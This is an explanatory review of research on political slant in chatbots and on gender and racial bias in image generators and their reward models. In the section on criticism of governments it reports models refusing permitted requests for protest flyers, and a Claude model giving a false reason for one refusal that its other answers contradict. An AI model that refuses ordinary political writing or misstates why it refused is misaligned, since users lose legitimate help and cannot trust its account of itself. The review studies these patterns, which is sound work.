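Early audits often gave a chatbot a quiz written for people, such as the political compass test, and made it pick one of the listed answers. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticized one such study because its prompt was so restrictive that ChatGPT never declined to give an opinion. Röttger and colleagues examined the problem more systematically in 2024. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports that Röttger's team found that models changed their answers when they had to use the multiple-choice format, and changed them again after slight rewording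 or when they could reply freely.

Kamal and colleagues gave the test to four small open models, using ten differently worded versions of the same prompt. Randomness settings made little difference, but the prompt's wording strongly affected the economic score. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. By their figures, the non-political text significantly changed a score in 26 of 32 comparisons, and the political text did so in 24. On a good test of political views, political text should change the scores more, so the scores may partly reflect something else, such as how readily a model agrees with any statement. It's also possible that almost any fine-tuning disturbs a model's positions, as Bhatia and colleagues saw with ordinary instruction data.

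A newer study, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. The researchers gave three political quizzes to 26 models, and nearly all of the models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass. They also tried ten versions of the prompt on seven of the models. Differences between models explained 90 to 98 percent of the variation in scores, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 2 percent.

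The two results are compatible. Kamal and colleagues analyzed one model at a time, while Sakhawat and colleagues compared very different models, which makes any effect of wording a small share of the total variation. Sakhawat and colleagues also kept the statements and answer options fixed, so they did not test whether a model forced to choose a side would write something more balanced if it could. Tam used that possibility to explain why forced-choice studies find a left lean.

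The political compass's social scale is supposed to run from libertarian to authoritarian, but in Sakhawat and colleagues' results, models' scores on it were unrelated to their scores on another quiz's authority scale (correlation 0.03) and closely related to a scale of cultural progressivism (0.72). The quiz scores also did not predict the models' errors in rating the slant of 1,063 news articles. A quiz can distinguish models from one another fairly reliably, but it's a poor guide to how they will behave in other tasks.

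Repeating a quiz can reveal changes in a chatbot over time. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

### Slant as readers see it

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had models answer 30 political questions in their own words and asked Americans to judge the answers' slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 judgments comparing anonymous answers from 24 models. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers thought nearly every model's answer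 leaned left.

This is fairly strong evidence because people in both parties agreed, and Democrats had no obvious reason to see a slant toward their own side. But readers judge an answer against their own idea of the middle, and they may mistake an accurate statement for a slanted one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think such mistakes are unlikely to explain their results, because most of their questions are about values and can't be settled by facts.

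When they also told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republicans, and were more satisfied with the answers. But Phan and colleagues found that a similar instruction made Claude less helpful, which readers judging only slant and satisfaction might not notice.

### Answers in 30 words

In the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put questions from the same study to six newer models. The system prompt told them to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade level. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions, except that they allowed longer answers. A reporter marked whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

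OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, endorsing, for example, higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists left-only shares of 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Arya's developer, the right-wing social network Gab, advertises it as built on conservative principles. The test had about 30 questions, so each answer counts for around 3 percentage points, and Claude and Grok differ by one answer.

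OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce its findings. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The Post had asked each question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. The results therefore didn't come from a single unusual reply, but repeating the same prompt can't show how much the prompt affected them.

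A critic tested this by rerunning the experiment on two of the models and removing its restrictions one at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80 | 43 |
| No word limit | 62 | 17 |
| No added instructions at all | 34 | 9 |
| No added instructions, and only questions that divide the parties | 16 | 0 |

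The last row leaves out about a third of the questions because few Republicans favored the answer counted as right-leaning or few Democrats favored the one counted as left-leaning. One of these asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Only Gemini offered an argument for conquest, so the other models' opposition counted as left-leaning. The Decoder raises the related objection that some positions counted as right-leaning conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

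Much of the 80 percent therefore comes from the Post's instructions and choice of questions. A model limited to 30 words has to leave something out, but its choice of what to omit is still informative. GPT-5.5 mostly dropped the right-leaning arguments, while Gemini included both sides under the same limit.

An answer can present both sides and still favor one. The critic had language models grade the answers behind the last row again, this time looking for any preference between the sides. The models found at least a slight preference for the left in 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 percent of Claude's. Under the earlier grading, 16 percent of GPT-5.5's answers counted as left-leaning.

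### Writing tasks in Sweden

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models the kind of writing tasks that people give chatbots, such as speeches, opinion pieces and social media posts. They combined 77 tasks with 107 policy proposals before Sweden's September 2026 election. Each prompt had neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five positions, from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it, or marked them as refusals. Two people were due to check a sample of these labels but had not finished, so the classifier's accuracy is uncertain.

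Five of the six developers also appear in the Post's test. The last column of the table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's responses to neutral prompts were balanced or ambivalent.

| Developer | Left-leaning arguments only, Post (%) | Mostly balanced, Sweden (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80 | 77 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 11 |
| Anthropic | 43 | 31 |
| xAI | 40 | 9 |
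| Google | 7 | 43 |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most balanced in the Swedish test. The versions may not be identical, since Bruinsma and colleagues used the model OpenAI labels "GPT Chat Latest", but the two tests were only months apart. The Swedish test allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens, so length is a likely reason for the reversal. Length can't explain all the results, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, which were in both tests, rarely gave balanced texts in the Swedish test even with the longer limit.

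The task may explain their results, because the models seem to have supported much of what they were asked to write about, whichever side it came from. An opinion piece or a speech is supposed to argue for something, and even the neutral prompts could invite support. One example was a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, even though repeal would move the law in the opposite direction. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals.

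This makes it hard to place the models among Sweden's parties. Bruinsma and colleagues measured the distance between each model's score and each party's position, averaged over 97 proposals. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with distances of 1.45 to 1.52, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant.

A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. The parties' positions were all −2, −1, +1 or +2, so this model would be closest to the party with the fewest strong views, even though its texts took no party's side. A model that supported left-wing and right-wing proposals equally could also score near the middle. The distances therefore show that no model consistently followed one party's program, but they are weak evidence that any model is politically centrist.

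Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), presents the result more strongly than the paper does. By overall distance, Grok was in the middle too, almost equally close to the center-right Moderates and the Social Democrats, but it stood out on particular issues. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the others averaged −0.03. It also opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). This pattern is the study's best evidence of a political lean, because agreeing with every prompt would not produce it. The Post likewise found Grok entirely on the right on transgender rights, though Grok leaned left more often overall.

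How left-wing a model appears also depends on the country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier American study with a similar design found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden's politics are generally further left, for instance on taxes and welfare. The same answer on health care could therefore be left-wing in the United States and close to the center in Sweden.

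### Developers' own tests

OpenAI dislikes quizzes for much the same reasons as their academic critics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral question, a mildly liberal and a mildly conservative one, and an emotionally charged version from each side. A charged conservative question on immigration, for example, says that the country is "being invaded". OpenAI counts five kinds of bias:

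- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- echoing and intensifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another when the user didn't ask for that;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. All the models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote scored above zero.

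OpenAI has an interest in the outcome. It defined bias, wrote the questions and reference answers, and used its own GPT-5 thinking model as the judge, which meant the model also graded its own answers. The definition is still useful because it covers kinds of unfairness that a left–right score misses. But the score measures the amount of bias and not its direction. A model that always leaned slightly left could get the same score as one that leaned slightly left half the time and slightly right the other half.

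OpenAI also estimated, from a sample of actual use, that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The sample covered all kinds of requests, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, up to 1 percent of political responses could show bias. That would still be far below the Post's 80 percent, but the Post counted one-sided arguments in very short answers to contentious questions.

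Anthropic tests Claude with pairs of requests from opposing political sides and checks whether the model helps both equally. The test doesn't require a definition of the political center, because it compares the two replies only with each other. It is less suited to detecting a lean in answers to neutral questions, because a model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favor one when asked an open question. Anthropic has the same conflict of interest as OpenAI, because it both designs the test and trains Claude to be even-handed. Outsiders can at least run such tests themselves, as Phan and colleagues did with Anthropic's prompts.

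### Criticism of governments

Some audits look for differences in what a model will write. One is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. In March 2026, the Board asked ten models to criticize leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All the prompts were in English and were sent from Australia.

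On average, the models refused 14 percent of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
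| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

In five requests for each flyer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced one criticizing President Trump every time but did not produce one criticizing Xi Jinping. One refusal included the claim that the model could not write such material about any political leader, which its other answers contradict. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reason is not a reliable explanation of its behavior.

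The refusals don't appear to come from a bias toward restrictive governments. When the models did give a yes-or-no opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, and Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one. The models were less likely to answer that there were good reasons to join a protest against restrictive governments, but they often cited the danger to protesters.

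That danger could also explain many of the refusals. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, and the places with strict laws are also places where handing out a flyer can get someone arrested. The comparison can't separate a model's caution about the user's safety from deference to the law. Neither reason works well for Taiwan, which protects free speech. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests to criticize its authorities, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive places, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 47.5 and 7.5 percent. Perhaps these models treat anything connected with the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive. (The Board's figures on Taiwan for several other models conflict with its main results, apparently because some rows have the wrong labels.)

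Whether a model refuses also depends on the kind of request, so it can answer questions about politics but refuse to produce protest material. Llama models answered nearly all of Pan and Xu's questions about Chinese politics, but Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi.

The Board turned off the cloud providers' extra filters and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. Its results therefore describe the models that other companies build on. A chatbot app could refuse more or less often.

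### Answers that depend on the user

None of these audits tested a model that had a history with the person asking, though chatbots increasingly have one. ChatGPT's memory, for example, draws on earlier conversations even when the user never asked it to remember them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes how language models can also infer traits such as age, race and education from a person's location, hobbies and choice of words.

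Researchers at Princeton tested the effect of this memory in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, some about where the candidates stood on an issue and others about whom to vote for. The participants told the researchers their politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

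The extension sent ChatGPT each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the difference between the two answers without memory gives an estimate of chance variation. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

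Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (roughly 0.1 points on the scale) more than two answers without memory did. With memory on, answers also moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This shift is small, about the same as moving one answer in ten by a single point. But it could be larger for some users, and ChatGPT's memory may contain far more about people who often discuss politics with it. Turning memory off doesn't remove all personalization, because the model often still receives the user's name and general location.

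An audit that averaged over all users could miss this effect, because slightly more left-leaning answers for Democrats and slightly more right-leaning answers for Republicans would cancel out. Schaul quotes Hall as saying that people in the earlier study preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, so users may not want answers that tilt toward their side.

The tilt was also hard to see. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the researchers think the tilt comes mainly from what the answers emphasize. Just before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. Both findings can be true, because even a rare recommendation is newsworthy and the Princeton study covered only ChatGPT.

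Some details changed between versions of the Princeton results. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes an earlier version in which answers with memory cited government websites slightly less often. The later version reports no substantial difference in sources. Members of an MIT team studying the same question told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias.

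## Comparing image generators with the images they were trained on

A correlation between a language model's positions and its training data can't show whether the model is more one-sided than the data. This is easier to study in image generators, because researchers can count what the images show, such as how many of the engineers are women. Bias amplification means that an imbalance is larger in a model's output than in its training data.

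To compare an image generator with its training data, researchers have to find the training images that correspond to a prompt, usually by searching the captions. If a generator produces few images of women for "a photo of an engineer", a researcher can collect the training images with "engineer" in the caption and count the women in them.

### Matching occupations through captions

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared generated images with training images for 62 occupations. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator whose training data came from the English part of LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training images and generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]". They labeled gender with CLIP, an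 OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a text, and kept only images with a single face and a gender label to which CLIP assigned a probability of at least 90 percent.

Their measure compares how far each set of images is from an even split:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent of those in the generated ones, so the amplification was 40 − 25, or 15 percentage points. The formula would give zero if an occupation went from 60 percent women to 40 percent, so the researchers left out occupations in which the majority changed.

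Stable Diffusion appeared to amplify the gender bias in its training data by an average of 12.57 points across occupations and prompts. But the result for engineers depends on which captions are counted. Women made up 40 percent of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned gender, but only 10 percent in those whose captions didn't, the same as in the generated images. The second group is the better comparison because the prompts didn't mention gender either, and it shows no amplification for engineers.

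The two groups differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. If 20 of 100 mechanics were women, then at those rates about 6 women and 56 men would have captions that don't mention gender, and only 10 percent of that group would be women. A generator that learned perfectly from these captions would draw very few women for "mechanic", even though it would draw women for "female mechanic".

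Captions and prompts also differ in other ways. Training captions with the word "president" often refer to the head of a company or an association, while Stable Diffusion tends to depict a national leader when given the word. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected the 500 captions for each occupation that were closest in meaning to the prompt, as measured by a language model. The table shows how each correction changed the average amplification.

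| Training images used for comparison | All four prompts (points) | "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]" (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption with the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 | 6.49 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 |
| Both corrections | 4.35 | 1.11 |

After both corrections, amplification remained reliably different from zero for only two of the four prompts. It was largest for the portrait prompt, at 8.72 points.

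The team also used the training captions themselves as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but many of these captions mention gender, and the generator followed the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions that don't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is small but reliably above zero. This is a better estimate of what the generator adds.

Whatever causes the gap, someone who asks for an engineer still gets a woman about one time in ten. But the cause affects the likely remedy. Because much of the gap comes from how people write captions, Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble real prompts. Automatic captioning could make the problem worse if the captioning model mentions everyone's gender. No training caption would then resemble a plain request for "an engineer", and the data would give the generator little guidance on whom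 to draw.

The comparison also depends on how training images are matched to prompts. *Fair Diffusion* (2023), by Friedrich and colleagues, selected training images by how well they matched the prompt, without relying on captions. Stable Diffusion's images were on average more biased than the training images, but they were about equally biased for "coach" and less biased for "aide". This method keeps caption writers' habits from affecting the selection, but it relies on what a model has learned to associate with the word "coach", which may itself be stereotyped.

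Comparisons of text have the same difficulty. News articles may support a tax more or less often than pages where someone answers a direct question about it, and those pages are closer to what a chatbot writes.

### Labeling the people in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled people by apparent gender and race across nearly all of LAION-400M, an older collection of about 400 million captioned images. The researchers had recovered 376 million of the images. They used software to find the people in each one and removed those too small to judge, which left nearly 200 million people. Three models that can describe images then labeled a sample of these people. The team trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, and used the classifiers to label everyone else.

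About 42 percent of the people were men and 35 percent women, with the rest unclear or mixed. More than half had no clear race label. White people made up about 28 percent, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. Relative to their share of the whole dataset, men appeared 57 percent more often with captions that contained words about crime, Black people 51 percent more often, and Middle Eastern people 206 percent more often.

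Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well the data predict a model's gender bias. For each of more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the share of women in the training images and in 100 images from Stable Diffusion. The two shares had a correlation of 0.80, and a straight line through the results explained about 64 percent of the variation between words. For versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a straight line explained 57 to 71 percent, depending on the test images.

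The team summarizes this by saying that the data predict 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. This is strong evidence, from far more words than the 62 occupations, that the data largely determine which roles a generator draws as male or female. It doesn't mean that the data cause that share of the bias or that the generator adds the rest. Like the correlations for language models, this measure can't detect amplification. Some of the unexplained variation may come from mismatched captions, and some from Stable Diffusion having trained on parts of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't White.

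### How sampling changes the result

A generator's output also depends on the settings for sampling, the step-by-step removal of noise. Developers choose the strength of guidance, the number of steps and whether to add fresh noise along the way.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, tested image generators without prompts or guidance. They trained the generators on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits, then compared 10,000 generated faces with real ones. For clear-cut traits, such as being male or wearing glasses, the shares in generated and real images differed by an average of only 0.71 percentage points. Learning to imitate images therefore seems to add little imbalance by itself, although celebrity portraits are much simpler than the range of images on the web.

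Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the sampling settings without changing each model's weights. They trained small models on data with a known imbalance. One dataset contains handwritten digits, with most examples of each digit on a background of its own assigned color. Another contains faces, where 95 percent of those labeled young are women and 95 percent of those labeled old are men.

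The models' images were less imbalanced than the training data under weak guidance and more imbalanced under strong guidance. Taking more steps also tended to increase the imbalance when the software added fresh noise. The added noise produced fewer of the rare images, although Roos and colleagues had expected it to produce more. They suggest that most paths from noise to a finished picture lead to the common type, so a random jump is more likely to leave a rare path than to join one.

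They also used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate portraits of lawyers. As the number of steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. A score for picture quality stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. The process added no fresh noise, so the pattern from the small models doesn't fully apply here. The result shows that the imbalance depends on the settings. It doesn't show whether the imbalance exceeds that in the training data, because the researchers had no matching figure for lawyers there.

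These results make it harder to say what a generator has learned. Roos and colleagues suggest that images made with very many steps come closest to showing the learned distribution, because the software then follows the equations almost exactly. Guidance would also have to be turned off, and few users see images made this way.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide the total bias into two parts:

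model bias = share of women at a reference guidance setting − target share

guidance bias = share of women at the chosen setting − share at the reference setting

Suppose the target is for 50 percent of images to show women, and a generator produces 40 percent without guidance and 25 percent with it. The model bias is −10 percentage points and the guidance bias is −15, so retraining the model to remove the model bias would still leave the guidance bias, which is larger.

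The team tested three generators on 33 occupations at five guidance settings. In the newest, FLUX.2, the share of women for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points between settings. For 25 of the occupations, the team also checked whether guidance increased the share of whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the US. In FLUX.2, it did so in 96 percent of tests for mostly male occupations but 40 percent of tests for mostly female ones. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75 and 71 percent.

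This fits the mathematics of guidance, in which the direction of the effect depends on what a generator draws without a prompt. Both generators seem to draw more women than men without one. Guidance raised the share of women in an occupation only if that share started above about 61 to 63 percent. Below that level, guidance tended to lower the share, so it could turn a slight female majority into a male one.

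When Kim and colleagues shifted the estimate that the generators make without a prompt towards men, this turning point moved to 52 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 and 50 percent in FLUX.2. Nothing else about the generators changed, so this is good evidence that the shift caused the move. Guidance may also explain some of the 4.35 points that remained in Stable Diffusion 1.4, since Seshadri and colleagues tested only one guidance setting.

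### Filtering before training

A comparison with the training data misses any imbalance that developers introduced when they selected the data. To build its datasets, LAION used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions well enough. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the same kind of filter, which keeps the best-matching 30 percent of DataComp's pool of 12.8 billion captioned images. The filter was more likely to discard material related to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men, and more likely to keep material related to Western countries. Some groups that were already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their images than common groups did. The researchers didn't train an image generator, so the study doesn't show how much these losses change the output.

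In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for DALL-E 2. OpenAI set the filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, even if that meant losing many harmless images, and they removed about 5 percent of the data. To test how filtering affected a generator's output, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on the original data drew more men than women, while the one trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

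OpenAI suggested two reasons. Sexualized images in the data may have shown women more often than men, and the filters may have been more likely to flag images of women. Filtering also made the word "woman" 14 percent less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6 percent less frequent.

That difference is modest. If both words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would make up about 48 percent of their combined uses afterward. Such a small change can't easily explain a near disappearance of female chief executives, unless the filter removed many more women from business images than from others or sampling enlarged the change. OpenAI gave no counts for the "ceo" images, so the size of the effect is unclear.

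To correct the imbalance, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its illustration starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats remain, and counting every dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, and calculated

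weight = probability of original / probability of filtered

An image with an 80 percent probability of coming from the original data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values, and a retrained GLIDE behaved much more like the unfiltered version. The method restores the balance that existed before filtering, so any imbalance in the original data remains.

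For DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to reduce the bias against drawing women. By default, the new model tended to draw people who looked White, female and young. The looser filters could have contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation because OpenAI noted similar tendencies in DALL-E 2.

### Judging gender and race from appearance

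People in generated images have no actual gender or race, and the millions of people in web images haven't been asked about theirs. Researchers therefore use software that labels people by appearance, usually with only two gender categories. These labels can't identify nonbinary people, and they may rely on the stereotypes that a study is trying to measure. When Girrbach and colleagues compared their gender classifier with human judgments, it never confused men with women, but it sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to people whose gender the annotators had marked as unclear. A classifier that treats a hard hat as a sign of a man will make construction workers look more uniformly male than they are.

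Using the same classifier on training and generated images removes some errors, but only if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose women make up 10 percent of an occupation in both sets, and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of men as women in real photographs but only 1 percent in generated images. The measured share of women will then be 14.5 percent in the training data and 10.9 percent in the output. This 3.6-point difference looks like amplification, and is almost as large as the amplification Seshadri and colleagues found after both corrections.

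Traits without a sharp boundary are even harder to compare. In the celebrity images, the average difference between real and generated faces was 3.25 points for traits such as "young" and "smiling", compared with 0.71 for clear-cut traits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger difference to the many faces that lie close to the classifier's dividing line. A slight change in how the generator draws skin, for example, could move many of them from "old" to "young".

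Such errors matter less when gaps are large. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion and compared them with US workforce statistics. Women are 48 percent of American scientists but made up 1 to 18 percent of the scientists in the images. On average, the share of women was 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the workforce, depending on the model. Gupta and Brown also call this amplification, but they compared the images with the workforce, not the training data, so their results can't show whether the imbalance came from the data or the generator. It also isn't always clear which workforce figure to use. For example, the prompt said only "cleaner", but women are about 29 percent of janitors and 89 percent of housekeeping cleaners.

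Their classifier, DeepFace, agreed with one of the researchers on 48 of 50 images. But they set it to return a label even when it finds no face, and a scene of someone at work may not show a face clearly. If DeepFace tends to label such images as male, the measured gaps would be too large. Their finding that bias rose and then partly fell across the four generations is also uncertain, because they used the same guidance setting throughout, and guidance can affect each model differently.

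Race is harder to judge than gender. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people's race labels agreed at 0.654, and the classifier agreed with them at 0.638 on average. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and a better one might not help much when people disagree about what they see. Disagreement was common between White, Latino and Middle Eastern labels, so a small change in the balance of those groups between training data and output could come from the labeling alone.

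## What preference scoring and prompt revision do to generated images

Comparing a generator's pictures with its training images shows what the generator adds as it learns to imitate them. For many generators, developers also use reward models to favor pictures people like, and language models to rewrite users' requests before the generator receives them. Both steps can change who appears in a picture.

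### Reward models and the starting noise

Image reward models such as PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are trained on people's choices between generated pictures. Developers use the scores to select training data, fine-tune generators and pick the highest-scoring of several pictures, so a bias in the scores can enter a product at any of these steps.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested the effect of these scores with a method called ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. The software scores the picture with a reward model, works out which change to the noise would raise the score, and repeats:

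new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(old noise) + λ × reward]

The gradient is the direction in which the quantity in brackets rises fastest, and η is the size of each step. The term K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

In one experiment, the prompts named a race and a sex, as in "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". Optimizing the noise for PickScore raised the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier has four levels, and the researchers counted everything above the lowest, so these figures include mildly suggestive pictures. The amount of bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

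Another experiment used prompts that named neither race nor sex, such as "a photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman. They then optimized that noise to raise the image's score from HPS, ImageReward or CLIP, and used a classifier to label the person before and after. With both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people ended up classified as showing White people. Across all the non-White groups, the share was 89 percent for HPS, 76 percent for ImageReward and 36 percent for CLIP, which scores only the match with the prompt. Pictures of White people were nearly always still classified as White. Optimizing for ImageReward also turned more than 39 percent of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

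The reward models seem to have caused the shift toward White people. The starting noise for these pictures was hard to find, so almost any change to it might have made the generator produce a White person, as it usually does. But when the researchers made λ negative, so that the software lowered the score, people who weren't White mostly stayed that way.

When Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of faces that differed mainly in race and sex, HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest and Asian faces lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For occupations, reward models tended to give higher scores to faces of the sex that holds more of those jobs in the United States. This resembles the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues found in ratings of text. But men's faces still scored higher in many mostly female occupations, while women's faces did not score higher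 in mostly male ones.

Since the weights never changed, the experiment shows which images the reward models score highly, but not how much fine-tuning with those models would change a generator's images.

### A preference for attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced one such slant, a preference for attractive faces, from human raters to a fine-tuned generator. They had 47 people rank sets of four faces and then rate how attractive each face was. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The main analysis compared only the photographs, so differences in how well a model had drawn the faces could not affect it.

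Participants tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality. The tendency was stronger when they judged by aesthetic preference. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly may have led some of them to rate it as more attractive.

Researchers tested reward models by editing 100 celebrity portraits, changing one of 40 labeled traits at a time. For four of the five models trained on human preferences, including PickScore and two versions of HPS, "attractive" was the trait most closely correlated with the score (0.49 to 0.68). The correlation was weaker (0.30) for ImageReward, whose instructions to raters put less emphasis on personal taste.

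CLIP served as a control because it was not trained on preferences. Attractiveness was not among the five traits most closely correlated with its scores. Several of the reward models are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the preference for attractive faces probably came from the human ratings.

The effect can be strong enough to override a request. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces that a classifier scored at 0.15 for attractiveness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers optimized the noise for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. They also fine-tuned two generators, one with HPSv2.1 and the other with PickScore. As training went on, the faces became more attractive, younger, and more often female. The slant therefore appears with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, as well as with methods that adjust the noise.

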